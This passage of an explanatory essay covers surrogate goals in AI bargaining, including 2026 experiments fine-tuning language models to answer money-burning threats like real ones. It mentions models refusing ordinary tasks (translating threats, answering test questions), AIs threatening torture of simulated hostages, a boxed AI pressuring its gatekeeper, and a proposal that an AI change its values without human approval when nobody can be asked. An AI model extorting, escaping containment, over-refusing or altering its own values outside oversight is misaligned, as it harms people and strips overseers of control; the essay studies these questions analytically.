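DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. They show that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player will be willing to renegotiate at least to the point where both get their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither side can do better without hurting the other. In the scheduling example, the efficient outcomes are slots 1 and 2. Each person gets 1 from the one they like less, the same as from slot 3. Offering slot 3 as a fallback is safe because the other side gets no more from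 it than from accepting your favorite slot, so it gains nothing by being more stubborn.

In a research agenda on these improvements, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes the result as leaving neither side worse off than if it had fully conceded. The guardian would then lose at most 5 from each failed threat, the same as if it had given in, instead of 100, and at most 50 instead of 1,000 across all ten. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that their method can't guarantee more than this.

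The result depends on each side believing that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this belief could fail if agents set their demands using crude information, such as whether the other side uses these improvements. An agent might decide to demand more from anyone willing to soften the consequences of conflict.

An agent that knows failed bargaining has become harmless also has a motive to bargain harder. If the guardian's makers give it a surrogate goal and then train it to refuse more often because refusing is now safe, the rival will lose income and return to torture. The agenda discusses requiring an agent to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not accepted the improvement. It also says that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments, because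 an agent that already wants to avoid the surrogate outcome has a real stake in the threats it faces.

Oesterheld makes the more basic point that although the instructions in the desert example are better than the default, that doesn't show that the countries should choose them over some third option, such as committing to an aggressive demand. The agenda suggests looking for changes that improve every strategy the players might have started with, and DiGiovanni and colleagues attempt this.

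### Threateners who ignore the surrogate

A threatener may know things about its own costs that the target doesn't. Suppose running the useless program costs this particular rival 3 instead of 2, because its hardware is better suited to simulating people. Threatening the surrogate would earn it 420 and threatening torture would earn it 430, so it threatens torture. If the guardian gave in to 92 of every 100 surrogate threats instead of 90, the rival would earn 436 from the surrogate and switch to it. The guardian would pay only 10 more in ransom and prevent 1,000 in real harm. But rivals that would have accepted the surrogate anyway would also earn more, so the guardian should expect more threats. Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models this tradeoff for threateners with private costs such as damage to their reputation.

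Some threateners have no reason to switch to the surrogate. An AI that enjoys torture won't accept a useless computation instead. Neither will an AI that tortures a few hostages at the start to show that it is serious, unless it thinks running the computation would show this equally well.

Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat has several targets. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives also want her to live, and that each of them adopts a different surrogate goal. Bob may then prefer threatening to kill Alice, which puts pressure on the whole family, to threatening to make an object that only one of them hates. Simulated hostages would have the same appeal, since torturing them would distress everyone who cares about suffering. To deflect the threat, those people would need surrogates that overlap as much as their original concerns do. Baumann sees no obvious way to coordinate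 this, and some people might cheat by choosing a surrogate that nobody is likely to threaten.

### Could a gatekeeper adopt one?

The boxed AI's gatekeeper, Dave, can't decide to dread a useless computation the way he dreads torture. If he claimed to, the AI would have no reason to believe him. A surrogate goal also wouldn't help with his fear of being a copy, because that fear is about what might happen to him.

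Baumann thinks surrogate goals are more realistic for AI systems than for humans. He suggests that a society might be able to instill one in its next generation, and that the anger people feel when someone burns their flag may already work a little like a surrogate goal. Groups have also found ways to replace the harm of conflict without changing what anyone values. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat, in which two champions fight in place of their armies, as a possible precedent.

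An institution can separate the person who bears the harm from the one who responds to threats, as the two parliaments did. A bank could have an AI handle extortion attempts and instruct it to respond to threats against a surrogate just as it responds to real ones. Dave's laboratory could do the same, but if its policy is never to release the AI, it would have to refuse surrogate threats just as firmly. The surrogate would then matter only if the AI made threats anyway, by mistake or because it had committed itself to making them.

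### Building surrogate goals into language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning their own money. They know of no earlier experiments on surrogate goals.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner that it will spread damaging rumors unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumors would cost. Each scenario also has a pointless version, in which someone threatens to do something irrelevant, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. A model succeeds if it gives in to the money-burning threat as often as it originally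 gave in to the ordinary one.

The researchers first had to adjust the prompts, because some models never gave in to any threat, which makes a surrogate goal trivial to implement, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to ordinary ones. They then tried four methods:

- **A single prompt** explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning** trains the model further on examples, so that it answers money-burning threats as it would ordinary ones.
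- **A three-step procedure** uses separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- **The three-step procedure with a trained translator** uses a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

The three-step procedure hides the surrogate from the model that decides whether to give in. A model that knows the threat is harmless might be less likely to give in, just as the guardian would be tempted to refuse. The last prompt avoids this problem because it contains only an ordinary threat.

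Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, the three-step procedure came close, and the single prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than fine-tuning it on answers from the more capable GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, the three-step procedure produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios because the model often refused to translate threats.

The researchers also tested whether the new goal affected behavior when nobody was making threats, using 1,216 scenarios in which a model could prevent money from burning. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned step by step and by more than 10 when they didn't, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The single prompt also made Claude 3 Opus score much worse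 on general ability tests, apparently because it refused more questions, but didn't affect GPT-4's scores. The researchers favor the three-step procedure because it was nearly as accurate as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

These results show that a model can be made to respond equally to both kinds of threat, at least in simple cases. The models were old by the time the paper appeared, and newer ones may do better or be harder to persuade. The scenarios also allow only two responses, giving in or refusing. If a target could also run advertisements to counter the rumors, it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

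The experiments also had no threatener deciding which threat to make, so they don't test whether a surrogate goal would deflect threats. Small errors could prevent this. If the guardian gave in to 87 surrogate threats out of 100 instead of 90, the rival would earn 409 instead of 430 and would do better to threaten torture. The designer could compensate by making the model slightly more willing to give in to surrogate threats, but this would mean paying more ransom.

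The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later. Its researchers have the impression that the models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even with a lot of background material. They also worry that developers could rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The researchers suggest an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult a human, and they expect it to add very little risk of the AI acting against human interests. That low estimate depends on the AI judging correctly that nobody is left to ask and that its new goal really is a surrogate.
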